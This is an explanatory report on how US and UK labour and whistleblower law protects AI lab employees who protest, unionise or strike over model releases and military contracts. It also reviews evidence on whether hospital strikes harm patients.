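Section 502 of the 1947 Labor Management Relations Act may protect staff who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions". They are not legally on strike, so their employer can't permanently replace them, and a no-strike promise in a union contract does not bind them. But they need objective evidence of danger, and the danger must be at their own workplace. Staff could qualify if a dangerous biological experiment had gone wrong in their lab, but not because a model might help a stranger attack a hospital.

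### One letter, two wordings

Suppose 40 engineers, none of them supervisors, want their company to delay a model. Their first draft reads:

> Our tests show that this model can help an amateur break into hospital computers. Patients could die if we release it. We ask the company to wait until the safeguards work.

The engineers are employees and they are acting together, so they pass those two tests. They would probably fail on purpose, because they have written only about patients, like the bus drivers who wrote only about children. If they publish the letter, they also risk the fate of the technicians in Charlotte, since they are attacking a product without mentioning any dispute over their work. Their second draft makes the same request:

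> Our tests show that this model can help an amateur break into hospital computers. If we release it, those of us on call will have to deal with the attacks at night, and those who signed off the tests may have to defend themselves in court. Strangers have already threatened colleagues over earlier releases. The company also recruited us with a promise not to release models that fail these tests. We ask the company to wait until the safeguards work.

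This version has a good chance of protection. Night work is a working condition, and threats against staff are a safety problem. The fear of lawsuits is a less certain ground, because the engineers would have to show that staff, and not only the company, face a real risk of liability. The promise to recruits is the weakest. Even so, all four reasons concern the engineers themselves, and this link to their jobs would also help them against a charge of disloyalty.

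The engineers may still be protected even if they care mostly about the patients. Shahriari-Parsa, citing an earlier board decision, explains that employees' private motives don't determine whether their activity has a protected purpose. But the grievances have to be real. If nobody is ever on call and nobody has received a threat, a judge is likely to discount those complaints and treat the letter as being about something else.

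The safer wording can make the letter less effective. Readers may take engineers less seriously when they write about night shifts and lawsuits than when they write that patients could die. The company could also respond by hiring more people for the night shift and paying for lawyers, then release the model on schedule.

### Is a company's mission a working condition?

*Profit, Mission, and Protest at Work* (Crain, 2024) proposes an interpretation of the National Labor Relations Act that would protect employees who protest when their company breaks a promise it used to recruit them. Companies advertise social commitments partly to attract and keep staff, and some people accept lower pay or work harder because they believe in those commitments. Crain argues that a commitment used this way works like a fringe benefit, so employees who protest when the company abandons it are defending something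 they were given in exchange for their labour. On this reading, the Act should protect them as it would if the company had cut their health insurance.

The argument fits AI labs quite well, since several of them recruit staff by appealing to a mission to make AI safe or beneficial. Google's 2018 promise not to build AI weapons is a good example. It was specific and public, and people who joined before Google removed it in 2025 could have relied on it when they chose the job. A general promise to benefit humanity would be much harder to use, because managers and staff can both claim to be keeping it.

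Employers can object that deciding what a business does is management's job. Crain accepts that labour law has long treated it that way, leaving a company's mission to the employer alone. If a mission were a working condition, employees could turn any change of strategy into a labour dispute, and cautious companies might stop making promises. Companies also have a constitutional right to free speech, which they could invoke to defend control over their public image.

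The objection about managerial control is weaker than it looks when staff only want to protest, because under Crain's proposal a company could still release its model or sign its defence contract. It couldn't dismiss people for objecting that these decisions broke a promise it had used to recruit them. The objection is stronger if the company would also have to negotiate over its mission with a union, which is a separate legal question.

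Existing US law favours employers on this question. Whole Foods, the grocery chain, publicly supported the black community after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, but disciplined employees who wore Black Lives Matter masks at work. A labour board judge ruled for the company in December 2023, finding that the masks were not connected to employees' working conditions.

Home Depot employees had a better argument, because staff at one store had already complained to managers about racism there. One of them wrote "BLM" on his work apron, and in 2024 the board ruled that the Act protected this as part of the earlier complaints. A federal appeals court threw out that ruling in 2025. It held that the store's circumstances, including its closeness to where Floyd died, justified banning the message even if it was protected activity. A documented workplace grievance therefore helps, but may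 not be enough.

### Google's 2019 dismissals

A case against Google nearly resolved whether employees can protest against their company's customers. In late 2019 Google dismissed five activists. Several had organised against possible work for US Customs and Border Protection, and some had helped with early efforts to form a union. One of the five, Kathryn Spiers, had written a browser pop-up that appeared when colleagues visited the website of a firm Google had hired to advise it on labour unrest. The pop-up told them that they had a right to take part in protected concerted activities.

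Google said it had dismissed the engineers for breaking data security rules. OpenAI said its dismissals in 2026 were for mishandling sensitive information. Such rules are difficult for staff because they often have to look for documents to learn what their company is planning, and the company may well need to limit who can read them. Paul Duke, one of the dismissed Google engineers, argued that the case depended on whether Google enforced its policy selectively against organisers.

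In December 2020 the labour board's lawyers accused Google of illegally spying on workers and dismissing two of them, Spiers and Laurence Berland, according to Fortune (2020). Under President Trump, the board's lawyers had rejected the other three workers' claims, but they revived them after President Biden replaced the general counsel, who decides which cases to prosecute. Employees can't take a Section 7 claim to court themselves, so their case depends heavily on who is general counsel.

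At the trial, which began in August 2021, a lawyer for Google argued that its employees had no right to protest against its clients. The case ended without a ruling on this argument. Berland settled separately, the remaining workers settled in March 2022, and the judge then dismissed the case, as Dave and Love reported for Reuters. Vice's *Google Settles With 4 Engineers Over Complaint It Fired Them for Organizing* adds that the terms were confidential and that none of the four engineers in this settlement got their jobs back. They also withdrew a California lawsuit accusing Google of breaking the "Don't Be Evil" promise in its code of conduct, so no court ruled on that claim either.

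The workers did gain something from the case. The proceedings exposed Project Vivian, a campaign that Google's director of employment law said was partly meant to convince employees "that unions suck". Google's chief legal officer was due to testify, which may have encouraged the company to settle. But Spiers had spent two years trying to get her job back, and concluded that Google could fire anyone if it was willing to fight in court.

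Part of the reason is that the penalties are small. The board can order a company to reinstate people with back pay, but Fortune (2021) notes that it can't impose punitive damages and that appeals can take years. Back pay normally excludes anything the person earned elsewhere in the meantime. An AI researcher who finds another job within a month might be owed very little, and the lab would have been rid of an organiser throughout the dispute.

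Amazon settled a case that raised similar questions before there was a ruling. It had dismissed two employees who organised climate walkouts and also supported its warehouse workers during the pandemic. Gaskins reports that the board's lawyers thought the support for warehouse workers was enough to make the dismissals unlawful, so they didn't consider the climate protests. A protest over AI may therefore give the board's lawyers an easier case to bring if it also takes up colleagues' working conditions.

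### The labour board in late 2026

Changfong-Hagen points out in *Don't Be Evil* that the board tends to favour employers under Republican presidents and unions under Democratic ones. In 2021 its acting general counsel wanted to protect work-related political and social justice advocacy even when employees had not explicitly connected it to their work. Under that approach, the engineers' first letter might have had a chance of protection.

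The board is now much less likely to rule that way. According to Jackson Lewis (2026), a law firm that represents employers, the Senate confirmed James Macy in August 2026 as the board's third Republican member, alongside Scott Mayer and the chairman, James Murphy. The Senate also gave the only Democrat, David Prouty, a second term. One of the five seats is vacant. By custom the board needs three votes to overturn a precedent (Teachout, 2026, *Additional NLRB Member Opens Door to Reverse Union-Friendly Decisions*), and the Republicans now have them.

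They used those votes within weeks. On 23 September the board made it easier for employers to discipline people who behave abusively during protected activity, according to Littler's *NLRB Returns to Mixed-Motive Standard for Punishment of Employee Misconduct* (2026). Nutter's *NLRB Reinstates General Motors Standard for Misconduct During Protected Activity* (2026) explains the restored test. An employee has to show that the employer knew of the protected activity and was hostile to it, but the employer can still win by proving that it would have punished the misconduct anyway. An engineer who insults an executive while arguing about a release is therefore easier to dismiss than a year earlier. The general counsel has a list of other decisions for the board to reconsider, according to Law360's *NLRB Top Cop Announces 13 Precedents She Hopes To Shift*.

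The board may also stop working for a time. It needs three members to decide cases, and it lost that quorum when President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025, not regaining it until January 2026. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court ended the legal protection against removal for members of such agencies, according to Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026). With four members in office, the president would have to remove two to stop the board from deciding cases.

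### Whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws can protect one person who reports a public danger, which Section 7 generally doesn't. California's SB 53, an AI law signed in September 2025, forbids developers of the largest models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own safety rules. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate. The largest developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

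SB 53 would help a safety tester with alarming results more than Section 7 would, because the tester needs no colleagues and no grievance about working conditions. But the law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an ordinary engineer who finds the same results may fall outside it. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 protects employees who pass information to someone who can then decide whether to act on it. It does not protect those who take their evidence to a newspaper, sign a public letter or refuse to work on the model.

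An older California law protects employees in general when they report illegal conduct, but a company can release a dangerous model without breaking any law. Federal law has a similar gap. It protects staff who report securities fraud, which could help if a lab had misled its investors about a risk. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to cover reports of AI dangers and security failures directly, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year.

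## Can a union bargain or strike over how an AI system is used?

A union in Britain or the United States can make an employer negotiate over pay and hours, but generally not over which AI models it releases or who buys them. A strike over those decisions is likely to be unlawful in Britain and unprotected in the United States. A union has a better chance if it asks to change its members' own duties, such as by giving them a right to refuse certain projects. Staff at Google DeepMind in London want this right, and could become the first at a leading AI lab to win union recognition.

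### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The union drive at Google DeepMind began in February 2025, when Google dropped its promise not to build AI weapons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report. Staff joined the Communication Workers Union (CWU), which has a branch for technology workers. In April 2026, or early May by the union's own account, CWU members at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of asking Google to recognise the CWU and a second union, Unite. The vote shows agreement among members, but other staff could not vote, and WIRED did not report how many members the unions have.

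The members want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its promise about weapons. They also want an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds. One researcher told Nolan that staff might regain leverage through a seat in the company's ethics reviews, or even on the board of its parent, Alphabet.

Staff at DeepMind's offices around the world were also considering "research strikes". Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* reports that they would stop work expected to significantly improve core products such as Gemini. This would delay future versions of Gemini while the current one stayed available. DeepMind has about a dozen offices in Europe and North America, so managers could move some of the work between them. Nobody appears to have held a research strike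 yet.

Google refused to recognise the unions in May. It told Reuters that it had declined to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday" but would meet the unions through Acas, a state-backed conciliation service (Muvija M, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). That opened 20 working days of talks, which the two sides could agree to extend. The CWU welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months (CWU, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*, 2026).

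The talks failed. John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, complained that management had left the talks to its personnel staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union, for confirmation that they had enough support for a ballot.

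On 1 December Steinhorn reported that staff would vote soon, but gave no date. She said the union would represent 1,200 employees, while WIRED's figure was roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles. The difference matters because the committee has to settle which jobs the union would cover (the bargaining unit) before anyone can vote. British staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reached this stage in October. Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes a hearing to decide who belonged in their unit, after the two sides failed to agree about managers. DeepMind could have a similar dispute over researchers who lead small teams.

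These cases can take more than a year. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). The CWU and Unite had made an earlier application covering Google UK (Central Arbitration Committee, *CAC Outcome*, 2025). Google still had no recognised union in Britain the following May.

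### What Google would have to negotiate

If the unions win the ballot, Google will have to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays. British law limits compulsory recognition to those subjects unless the employer agrees to more. Steinhorn reports that Google's lawyers argue staff can't use the process to bargain over which contracts the company takes, and the law supports them. The unions know this too. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks employees to support bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and does not mention weapons.

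So Google would not have to discuss any of the demands about military work. Even on pay, the law requires the company to negotiate but not to reach an agreement.

Recognition would still help staff who object to an unsafe AI decision. A recognised union's representatives get paid time off for their duties and meet management regularly, and employees don't have to organise from scratch for each dispute. Google may have refused to bargain even over holidays because it expected a union founded on opposition to military work to press for more.

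Parliament made recognition easier to win through the Employment Rights Act 2025, which from April 2026 removed the requirement that at least 40% of the bargaining unit vote in favour. A union still needs a majority of the votes cast. In a unit of 1,200 people, the DeepMind unions would have needed at least 480 votes under the old rules. The organisers told Steinhorn they hope just over half of the office will vote. If 602 people did, 302 votes would now be enough.

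Under the easier test, a union that won with 302 votes could make Google negotiate, even though three-quarters of the office would not have voted for it. Management would probably doubt that the union could sustain a strike, so staff would gain a legal right to negotiate before they had leverage.

The Act also helps unions reach non-members. Since 30 October 2026, unions have had a right of access to workplaces, and employers that keep refusing can be fined up to £500,000, according to Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*. Three days later, Google announced that it would let another union, Prospect, talk to its roughly 7,000 British staff in person and online. Prospect hopes to win recognition and a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. A say over AI would need Google's consent, as would the DeepMind demands.

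Prospect's arrival could complicate the DeepMind campaign. A union usually can't force an employer to recognise it if another independent union already represents the same workers under an agreement with that employer. If Google chose to recognise Prospect for all its British staff, that agreement might block later claims by unions with more awkward demands. There is no sign that Google plans this, and so far it has given Prospect only access.

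### When British staff can strike lawfully

A union doesn't need recognition to call a strike, and it can strike over more subjects than it can force an employer to negotiate over. Strikers in Britain normally break their employment contracts, and a union that calls a strike commits a civil wrong by persuading them to do so. To be protected from being sued, the union must hold a ballot on industrial action, give notice, and act in a trade dispute, which is one between workers and their own employer that is "wholly or mainly" about matters such as terms of employment, duties, dismissals or discipline. The DeepMind members' 98% vote was about recognition, so it would not authorise a research strike.

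Without a trade dispute, the employer can ask a court to stop the strike before it starts. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), a broadcasting union that objected to apartheid threatened to tell its members at the BBC not to transmit the FA Cup final by a satellite that served South Africa. The Court of Appeal ruled for the BBC because the union was objecting to where the broadcast went, not to its members' terms of employment.

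Lord Denning, the senior judge, suggested that the union could have asked the BBC for a contract clause saying that members need not work on broadcasts that people in South Africa could watch. If the BBC had refused, he thought, that might have been a trade dispute. His remark was not needed to decide the case, so it does not bind later courts.

The DeepMind members' demand for a right to refuse projects looks very similar to Denning's clause. No court has decided whether staff at an AI company could strike for such a clause, so the arguments below are based on older cases and are not settled law.

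The best support comes from *P v National Association of Schoolmasters/Union of Women Teachers* (2003). Teachers refused to teach a disruptive boy whom their school had excluded and then taken back, and he sued their union. The House of Lords, then the highest court, held that a dispute over whether teachers had to follow the head's instruction to teach him was about their terms of employment, which it read broadly to cover what an employer can require people to do. By the same reasoning, engineers should be able to dispute an order to build a targeting tool.

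Google could answer with *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers' Federation* (1982), another House of Lords case. Lord Cross warned that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about terms of employment merely by asking the employer to write the demand into contracts. He seems to have had in mind the kind of drafting Denning suggested. Parliament also tightened the definition later that year. A dispute must now relate wholly or mainly to employment matters, whereas in 1977 it needed only to be "connected with" them.

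A court would look beyond the wording to decide what the dispute was mainly about. In *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner* (1983), telephone engineers at British Telecom refused to connect a new private competitor to the network. Their union argued that competition threatened jobs. The Court of Appeal thought the dispute was mainly about the government's policy of opening up and privatising the industry, so the union lost its protection. Google could use the CWU's own publicity to make a similar argument. When the DeepMind drive became public, Chadfield spoke of staff demanding an end to "military-industrial contracts", and the members' list of demands begins with the militaries that use Google's AI.

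The staff's position would also depend on how much military work they are asked to do. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind researcher who resigned in October 2026, worked on saving energy in electricity grids. If most members have similar jobs, a judge may suspect they want to change who Google sells to rather than their own duties. They could reply that the Pentagon uses Gemini, so anyone who improves Gemini contributes to military work.

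That reply makes it hard to decide how far the right should go. A right to refuse work only on custom-built military tools is clearly about duties, but it might cover very few people. If the right extended to any improvement to a model that a military uses, it would cover much of the lab, and Google could comply only by losing that work or dropping the customer. The wider the clause, the more it resembles the demand that failed in *BBC v Hearn*.

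Even a narrow clause might not stop a project. Google could give the work to someone else unless the people who refused were very hard to replace, like the nine engineers who declined to build the "air gap" in 2018.

A trade dispute must also be with the workers' own employer. If a British company employs the London staff and a different Google company signed the Pentagon contract, Google could argue that a dispute over the contract is with the wrong company. A demand about the staff's own duties avoids this problem, because only their employer can change those duties.

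A strike for a narrow right to refuse certain work seems to have a fair chance of being lawful if staff actually face that work and the union keeps to that demand. A strike to end the Pentagon contract would almost certainly be unlawful. Employers have an advantage in borderline cases because a judge often has only days to decide whether to block a strike, and a union that wins its case a year later has already missed its best time to strike.

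A research strike could also cost staff all their pay, even if it were lawful. In *Wiluszynski v Tower Hamlets* (1989), housing officers in east London refused for several weeks to answer councillors' enquiries, but did the rest of their jobs. The council had warned that it would not accept partial work, and the Court of Appeal held that it owed them no pay for the whole period. Google could give the same warning to researchers who refused to work on Gemini but did the rest of their jobs.

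British researchers would at least be safer from dismissal than American ones, who usually lose protection if they refuse only part of their work. British employees who are sacked for taking part in lawful official action can claim unfair dismissal, even if they refused only some tasks. The Employment Rights Act removed a limit that had generally confined this protection to the first 12 weeks of the action. It also cut the notice a union must give from 14 days to 10, and extended the period a strike ballot stays valid from six months to a year. Because a training run can last for months, the longer period lets staff choose when a stoppage would disrupt the schedule most.

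### Liguori and the lifelong ban on criticism

Liguori spent about eight months trying to change Google's policy from inside. After returning from maternity leave in August 2025, she wrote to her team about Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel's government. Breese (2026) reports in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* that a senior manager refused to let her discuss it in a team meeting. She then posted news articles in internal channels. She says that articles containing the word "genocide" were deleted for breaking a rule against aggressive language. She formally resigned on 20 October 2026, about six months after she stopped working in protest at the Pentagon deal.

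Her contract barred her from disparaging Google for the rest of her life. She told Breese she had always been ready to be fired, but that being sued by one of the world's richest companies was a different sort of risk. She spoke out anyway, and her colleagues began checking their own contracts. Dozens joined an internal discussion about the clause, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026).

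Google partly gave way within about two weeks. An executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the ban against people who had left, and Google changed new contracts so that the ban no longer applies after employment ends. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that staff want the same change made to existing contracts, because they don't want to rely on a statement that management could withdraw. One employee, quoted in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, argued that an unenforceable clause could only be there "to basically intimidate people".

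British law already overrides part of the ban. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, no contract can stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, which can include evidence of a crime or of danger to anyone's health or safety. This covers dangers to the public, which American labour law mostly leaves out. The worker must disclose information, not just an opinion, and the conditions are much stricter for going to a newspaper than to the employer or a regulator. A researcher who sent a regulator test results showing a danger to the public would have a good claim, but one who told a journalist that Google's military contracts were shameful probably would not.

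The clause also gives the unions a dispute they could lawfully strike over. It is part of the employment contract, so a demand to delete it is clearly about terms of employment, unlike a demand about the Pentagon. Google wouldn't have to negotiate over it under compulsory recognition, because it doesn't concern pay, hours or holidays. But the company has little reason to risk a strike to keep a restriction it has said it won't enforce against leavers. Deleting the clause would also make later campaigns easier, because staff would be free to speak.

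### The American rules on bargaining

American employers must negotiate with unions over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. In *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), the Supreme Court separated these from lawful subjects that either side may raise but neither may insist on. The employer had refused to sign any contract unless the union agreed to let employees vote on the company's last offer before striking. The Court held that this demand concerned the union's relations with its own members, not conditions of employment, so the company had broken the law by insisting on it.

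A union at an AI lab could propose an ethics board, but if that isn't a mandatory subject of bargaining, management could decline to discuss it and the union could not lawfully strike to get it.

Whether an employer must bargain over a business decision depends largely on how directly the decision concerns jobs. In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), a company in California replaced its unionised maintenance workers with a contractor's employees, who did the same work in the same plant. The Supreme Court held that the company should have bargained first. Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow. He said employers need not bargain over decisions "at the core of entrepreneurial control", and thought it hardly conceivable that they would have to negotiate about product design or sales.

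The Court moved closer to his view in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981). A cleaning company had ended an unprofitable contract with a New York nursing home and dismissed the 35 people who worked there. The Court distinguished choices with only an indirect effect on employment, such as product design and financing, from matters almost entirely about employment, such as work rules and the order of layoffs. Ending the cleaning contract fell in between, because it eliminated jobs but was a decision about the business. For such cases, the Court required bargaining only if the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business. It ruled that the company did not have to bargain over ending the contract, but did have to bargain over the effects, such as severance pay.

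Decisions to release a model or sell it to the Pentagon are unlikely to be mandatory subjects of bargaining, because they concern a lab's products and customers. A right to refuse certain tasks is more likely to qualify because it resembles a work rule, although no court has applied these cases to an AI lab. Staff could also bargain over the effects of a release, such as extra night shifts. A lab might even have a duty to bargain over replacing its engineers with AI agents that did the same work, since that seems similar to *Fibreboard*. American unions are therefore better placed to influence how a lab uses AI on its own staff than how its customers use it.

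American law also bans secondary boycotts, in which a union pressures one business because of a dispute with another. In January 1980, to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the International Longshoremen's Association told its members to stop handling Soviet cargo. Dockworkers in Boston refused to unload Russian wood for an American importer, Allied International, which lost business and sued.

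In *International Longshoremen's Association v. Allied International* (1982), a unanimous Supreme Court ruled against the union. The dockworkers had no dispute with the importer, the shipping line or the firm that employed them to unload the ship, yet those companies bore the cost of the boycott. The union argued that it was making a political protest and wanted nothing for its members. The Court held that the law had no exception for political boycotts, however sincere, and that the right to free speech did not protect this one.

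A union that stopped work until Google dropped a customer would be trying to make one organisation stop doing business with another, which is close to what the ban forbids. AI staff could try to distinguish their case by arguing that they object to Google's own choice to sign the Pentagon contract, whereas the Boston firms were caught up in a quarrel with Moscow, but the strike would still aim to end a business relationship. A clause in the union's contract might not solve the problem either, because since 1959 American law has prohibited most "hot cargo" agreements, in which an employer promises a union not to deal with some other business. A clause letting individual engineers refuse military work would be safer than one barring Google from selling to the military, but a court might strike it down too if its real purpose was to end the sales.

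## What do hospital strikes show about withholding care that people need?

Most studies of hospital strikes have found no clear rise in deaths, mainly because staff and managers keep emergency care going. But one of the most careful, a study of nurses' strikes in New York, found that nearly a fifth more patients died. Engineers who run an AI system that people depend on would face the same problem, since a strike that stopped the whole service could hurt people outside the dispute.

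### Nurses' strikes in New York

Gruber and Kleiner (2012), in *Do Strikes Kill?*, studied nurses' strikes in New York State from 1984 to 2004. They found that strikes raised in-hospital deaths by 18.3% and readmissions within 30 days by 5.7% among patients admitted during a strike.

The study covered 50 strikes at 43 hospitals. The economists compared each hospital's results during a strike with its own results in the rest of the year, and with those of other hospitals in the region at the same time. Neither a hospital that always treated very sick patients nor a flu outbreak that raised deaths across the region would therefore distort the result. In a draft with slightly higher estimates, Gruber and Kleiner (2010) estimated that the strikes led to 138 extra deaths among 38,228 patients, or about one in 280.

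Sicker patients don't seem to explain the increase in deaths. Admissions fell by more than a quarter during the strikes, but the patients who came were about as old and as ill as usual. Deaths had not been rising before the strikes, and the increase was concentrated among patients whose conditions needed the most nursing. The patients could still have differed in ways the records missed. The study also counted only deaths in hospital within ten days of admission, so some of the patients who died might have died soon afterwards even without a strike.

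Hiring replacement nurses did not seem to make patients safer. In the 13 strikes where newspapers reported replacements, admissions stayed near normal, while in the other strikes they fell by more than half. The added risk to each patient was about the same in both groups. If that is right, a hospital that hires replacements may do more harm in total because it exposes more patients to the risk. However, patients who are turned away still need treatment somewhere.

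Replacement staff may have struggled because they didn't know the hospital. After a 17-day strike on Long Island in 1999, a spokeswoman for the hospital conceded that working with them was different from working with "people who have worked here for five or ten years".

### Doctors' strikes

Studies of doctors' strikes have mostly found no rise in deaths. *Doctors' strikes and mortality* (Cunningham, Mitchell and colleagues, 2008) reviewed seven articles on five strikes between 1976 and 2003, which lasted from nine days to seventeen weeks. Deaths stayed level or fell in all five strikes.

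Essex, Weldon and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of health care strikes on patient mortality*, found 17 studies of strikes by doctors, nurses and other health workers. They pooled the 14 that measured deaths in hospital, including Gruber and Kleiner's. The risk of death during strikes was 0.91 times the usual risk (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 1.31), so the data are compatible with anything from a 37% fall in deaths to a 31% rise. This range includes the rise in New York, and Essex and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low, so their result does not refute Gruber and Kleiner's.

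England's strikes since 2016 have produced better evidence. In April 2016 junior doctors, who are qualified doctors below the senior rank of consultant, stopped work for 48 hours, including in emergency care. Economists at the Institute for Fiscal Studies compared hospitals that relied heavily on junior doctors with those that had more consultants. Emergency patients in the hospitals that relied on junior doctors were no more likely, on average, to die or be readmitted. But Black patients in those hospitals were readmitted more often, unlike white patients. The economists could not explain the difference, though they ruled out several causes, such as how ill the patients were.

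A later study, *Industrial action and emergency department attendances in England, 2022–2024* (Wyatt, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026), measured how long patients spent in 20 emergency departments instead of how many died. Patients spent 12.6% less time there when junior doctors (since renamed resident doctors) were on strike and 5.6% less when consultants were, but 7.2% more when both groups struck together. There were only four days of joint strikes, but the pattern makes sense because each group can cover for the other unless both are on strike.

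### Why the results differ

Hospitals cancel a lot of planned care during strikes. Surgery carries some risk, so fewer patients die from operations while surgeons are doing less surgery. Cunningham and colleagues thought this was the most important reason why deaths did not rise. They added that hospitals had moved staff to where they were most needed, that emergency care was available in every strike, and that the strikes may all have been too short to show the effects of going without a doctor.

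Residents' and nurses' strikes also differ in who steps in. In a residents' strike, patients often see a more experienced doctor than usual. Staff interviewed for *UK Health Workers' Experiences of Striking and Not Striking* (Essex and Smithard, 2026) said that care became quicker because consultants could make decisions on the spot. In a nurses' strike, the replacements may not know the ward, and nurses are the ones who notice when a patient is getting worse. Yet deaths did not change significantly at two American hospitals in the Essex review during nurses' strikes, one lasting five days and the other 63, so good preparation may offset some of this risk.

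Counting deaths in hospital can also hide harm. In August 2014, health workers in Mombasa, Kenya, went on strike for two weeks. Deaths at the main hospital fell by 37.5%, but attendance fell by 67.2%, so deaths per patient nearly doubled. Care may have got worse, but the rate could also have risen because people with minor illnesses stayed at home. Some people who stayed away may have died at home, so the fall in hospital deaths doesn't show that the strike was safe.

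Longer strikes in Kenya from 2016 to 2017 show the same difficulty. Doctors were on strike for 100 days and made little provision for emergencies, and many public facilities closed. *The impact of the nurses’, doctors’ and clinical officer strikes on mortality* (Kaguthi, Nduba and Adam, 2020) nevertheless found that deaths in the hospitals it studied fell during the doctors' strike, but hospitals record fewer deaths when they admit fewer patients.

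Harm from delayed care takes longer to appear. *Retrospective analysis of the national impact of industrial action* (Furnivall, Bottle and Aylin, 2018) found no measurable rise in deaths on strike days in England in 2016, but hospitals cancelled 101,109 more outpatient appointments than expected. According to Imperial College London, the researchers warned that deaths in hospital are probably the least sensitive measure of harm here, because poor care seldom kills people at once. A patient whose cancer test is postponed in April might die two years later, and a study of strike days would not include that death.

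A short doctors' strike with good cover probably kills few people, if any, and most of the harm falls on patients waiting for planned treatment. Very sick patients are at greater risk when nobody who knows the ward is there to watch them.

### How unions and hospitals agree emergency cover

Emergency cover starts with advance notice of the strike, which the law usually requires unions to give. Hospitals use the time to postpone operations, discharge patients who are well enough to leave and find people to cover for the strikers.

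Next, the union may exempt some members from the strike. Before nurses in England, Wales and Northern Ireland struck on 15 and 20 December 2022, their union, the Royal College of Nursing (RCN), published a list of services where they would keep working. It included chemotherapy, dialysis, intensive care and emergency care for children (RCN, 2022). Staffing in other services could fall to the level of a night shift or Christmas Day. HSJ, a health service magazine, reports that the union added some high-risk mental health and community services to the list after pressure from the UK's four chief nursing officers.

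Hospitals and local strike committees then settle the details. Under the RCN's rules in Northern Ireland, emergency departments automatically kept night-time staffing, but an employer that wanted more nurses than the rules allowed had to apply and explain what else it had tried.

Resident doctors have mostly walked out without exempting any units, leaving consultants and other senior staff to cover. They rely on a procedure for calling strikers back if that cover fails. NHS England's *Patient safety mitigation process ahead of industrial action* (2025) describes the procedure for the July 2025 strike. A hospital could request a recall only once the strike had begun and patients were at risk. The request went first to the clinical director of the service, then to the hospital's medical director, then to the regional medical director. If none of them could solve the problem, NHS England's national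 team reviewed the request and could pass it to the doctors' union, the British Medical Association (BMA).

The BMA made the final decision on each request for doctors to return, and they did not have to go back until it had confirmed the request. The exception was a mass casualty event, after which a hospital could contact doctors directly while the request was still pending.

If the union refuses a request for strikers to return, it may endanger a patient, but granting the request weakens the strike. Managers have an incentive to make such requests, because a returning striker can also keep routine work going. No neutral party settles disagreements between the two sides.

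Striking doctors have rarely been recalled to work. The BMJ's *Hospital leaders warned that failure to recall striking doctors risked patient safety* reports that 83 of the 90 hospital trusts that answered its questions made no recall requests during the first nine strikes, from March 2023 to January 2024. The other seven made 27 requests. The BMA approved one and rejected 24, and the trusts withdrew two. Some trusts found cover at the last minute, which supports the BMA's claim that they hadn't needed the strikers but also suggests that they had little margin for error.

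By the third day of the July 2025 strike, the BMA had granted nine requests and refused 18, according to *NHS chiefs and BMA in row over patient safety during doctors’ strike*. The union refused a request for a doctor to carry out prostate biopsies in Milton Keynes because it did not consider them urgent. NHS England's criteria included all essential cancer care. Both positions are reasonable, since a few days' delay will rarely change the outcome of prostate cancer but may be miserable for the patient.

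### The British disputes, 2022 to 2026

| Staff in England | Strikes | Emergency cover | How the dispute ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | December 2022 to May 2023 | Exempt units, with reduced staffing elsewhere | Too few members voted in June 2023 to continue |
| Consultants | Four strikes in 2023 | Christmas Day staffing | New pay deal in April 2024 |
| Resident doctors | 11 rounds, March 2023 to July 2024 | Mostly full walkouts, covered by senior staff | Pay deal in September 2024 |
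| Resident doctors | Four rounds, July 2025 to April 2026 | Full walkouts, covered by senior staff | Deal on pay and training in June 2026 |

The nurses offered the most protection to patients and got the weakest result of the three groups, but this doesn't show that protecting patients led to a worse deal. There are far more nurses than doctors, so each extra percentage point of pay costs the government more, and the nurses stopped after six strikes because they could not get enough votes to continue. The residents' first settlement was also partly due to luck, because it came soon after a general election brought in a government that wanted the strikes to end.

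The residents' second dispute ended after the BMA called off a strike planned for June 2026 so that members could vote on a new offer, which they accepted on 29 June. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Resident doctors agree deal with Government to end strikes* (2026) says that average pay will be 35.2% higher than four years earlier, and that the government will create up to 4,500 more training places. Many residents can't become consultants without one of these places. *Resident doctors accept government pay offer, ending three years of strikes* (Barber, 2026) reports that the union still regards the deal as only a step towards restoring the value of its members' pay.

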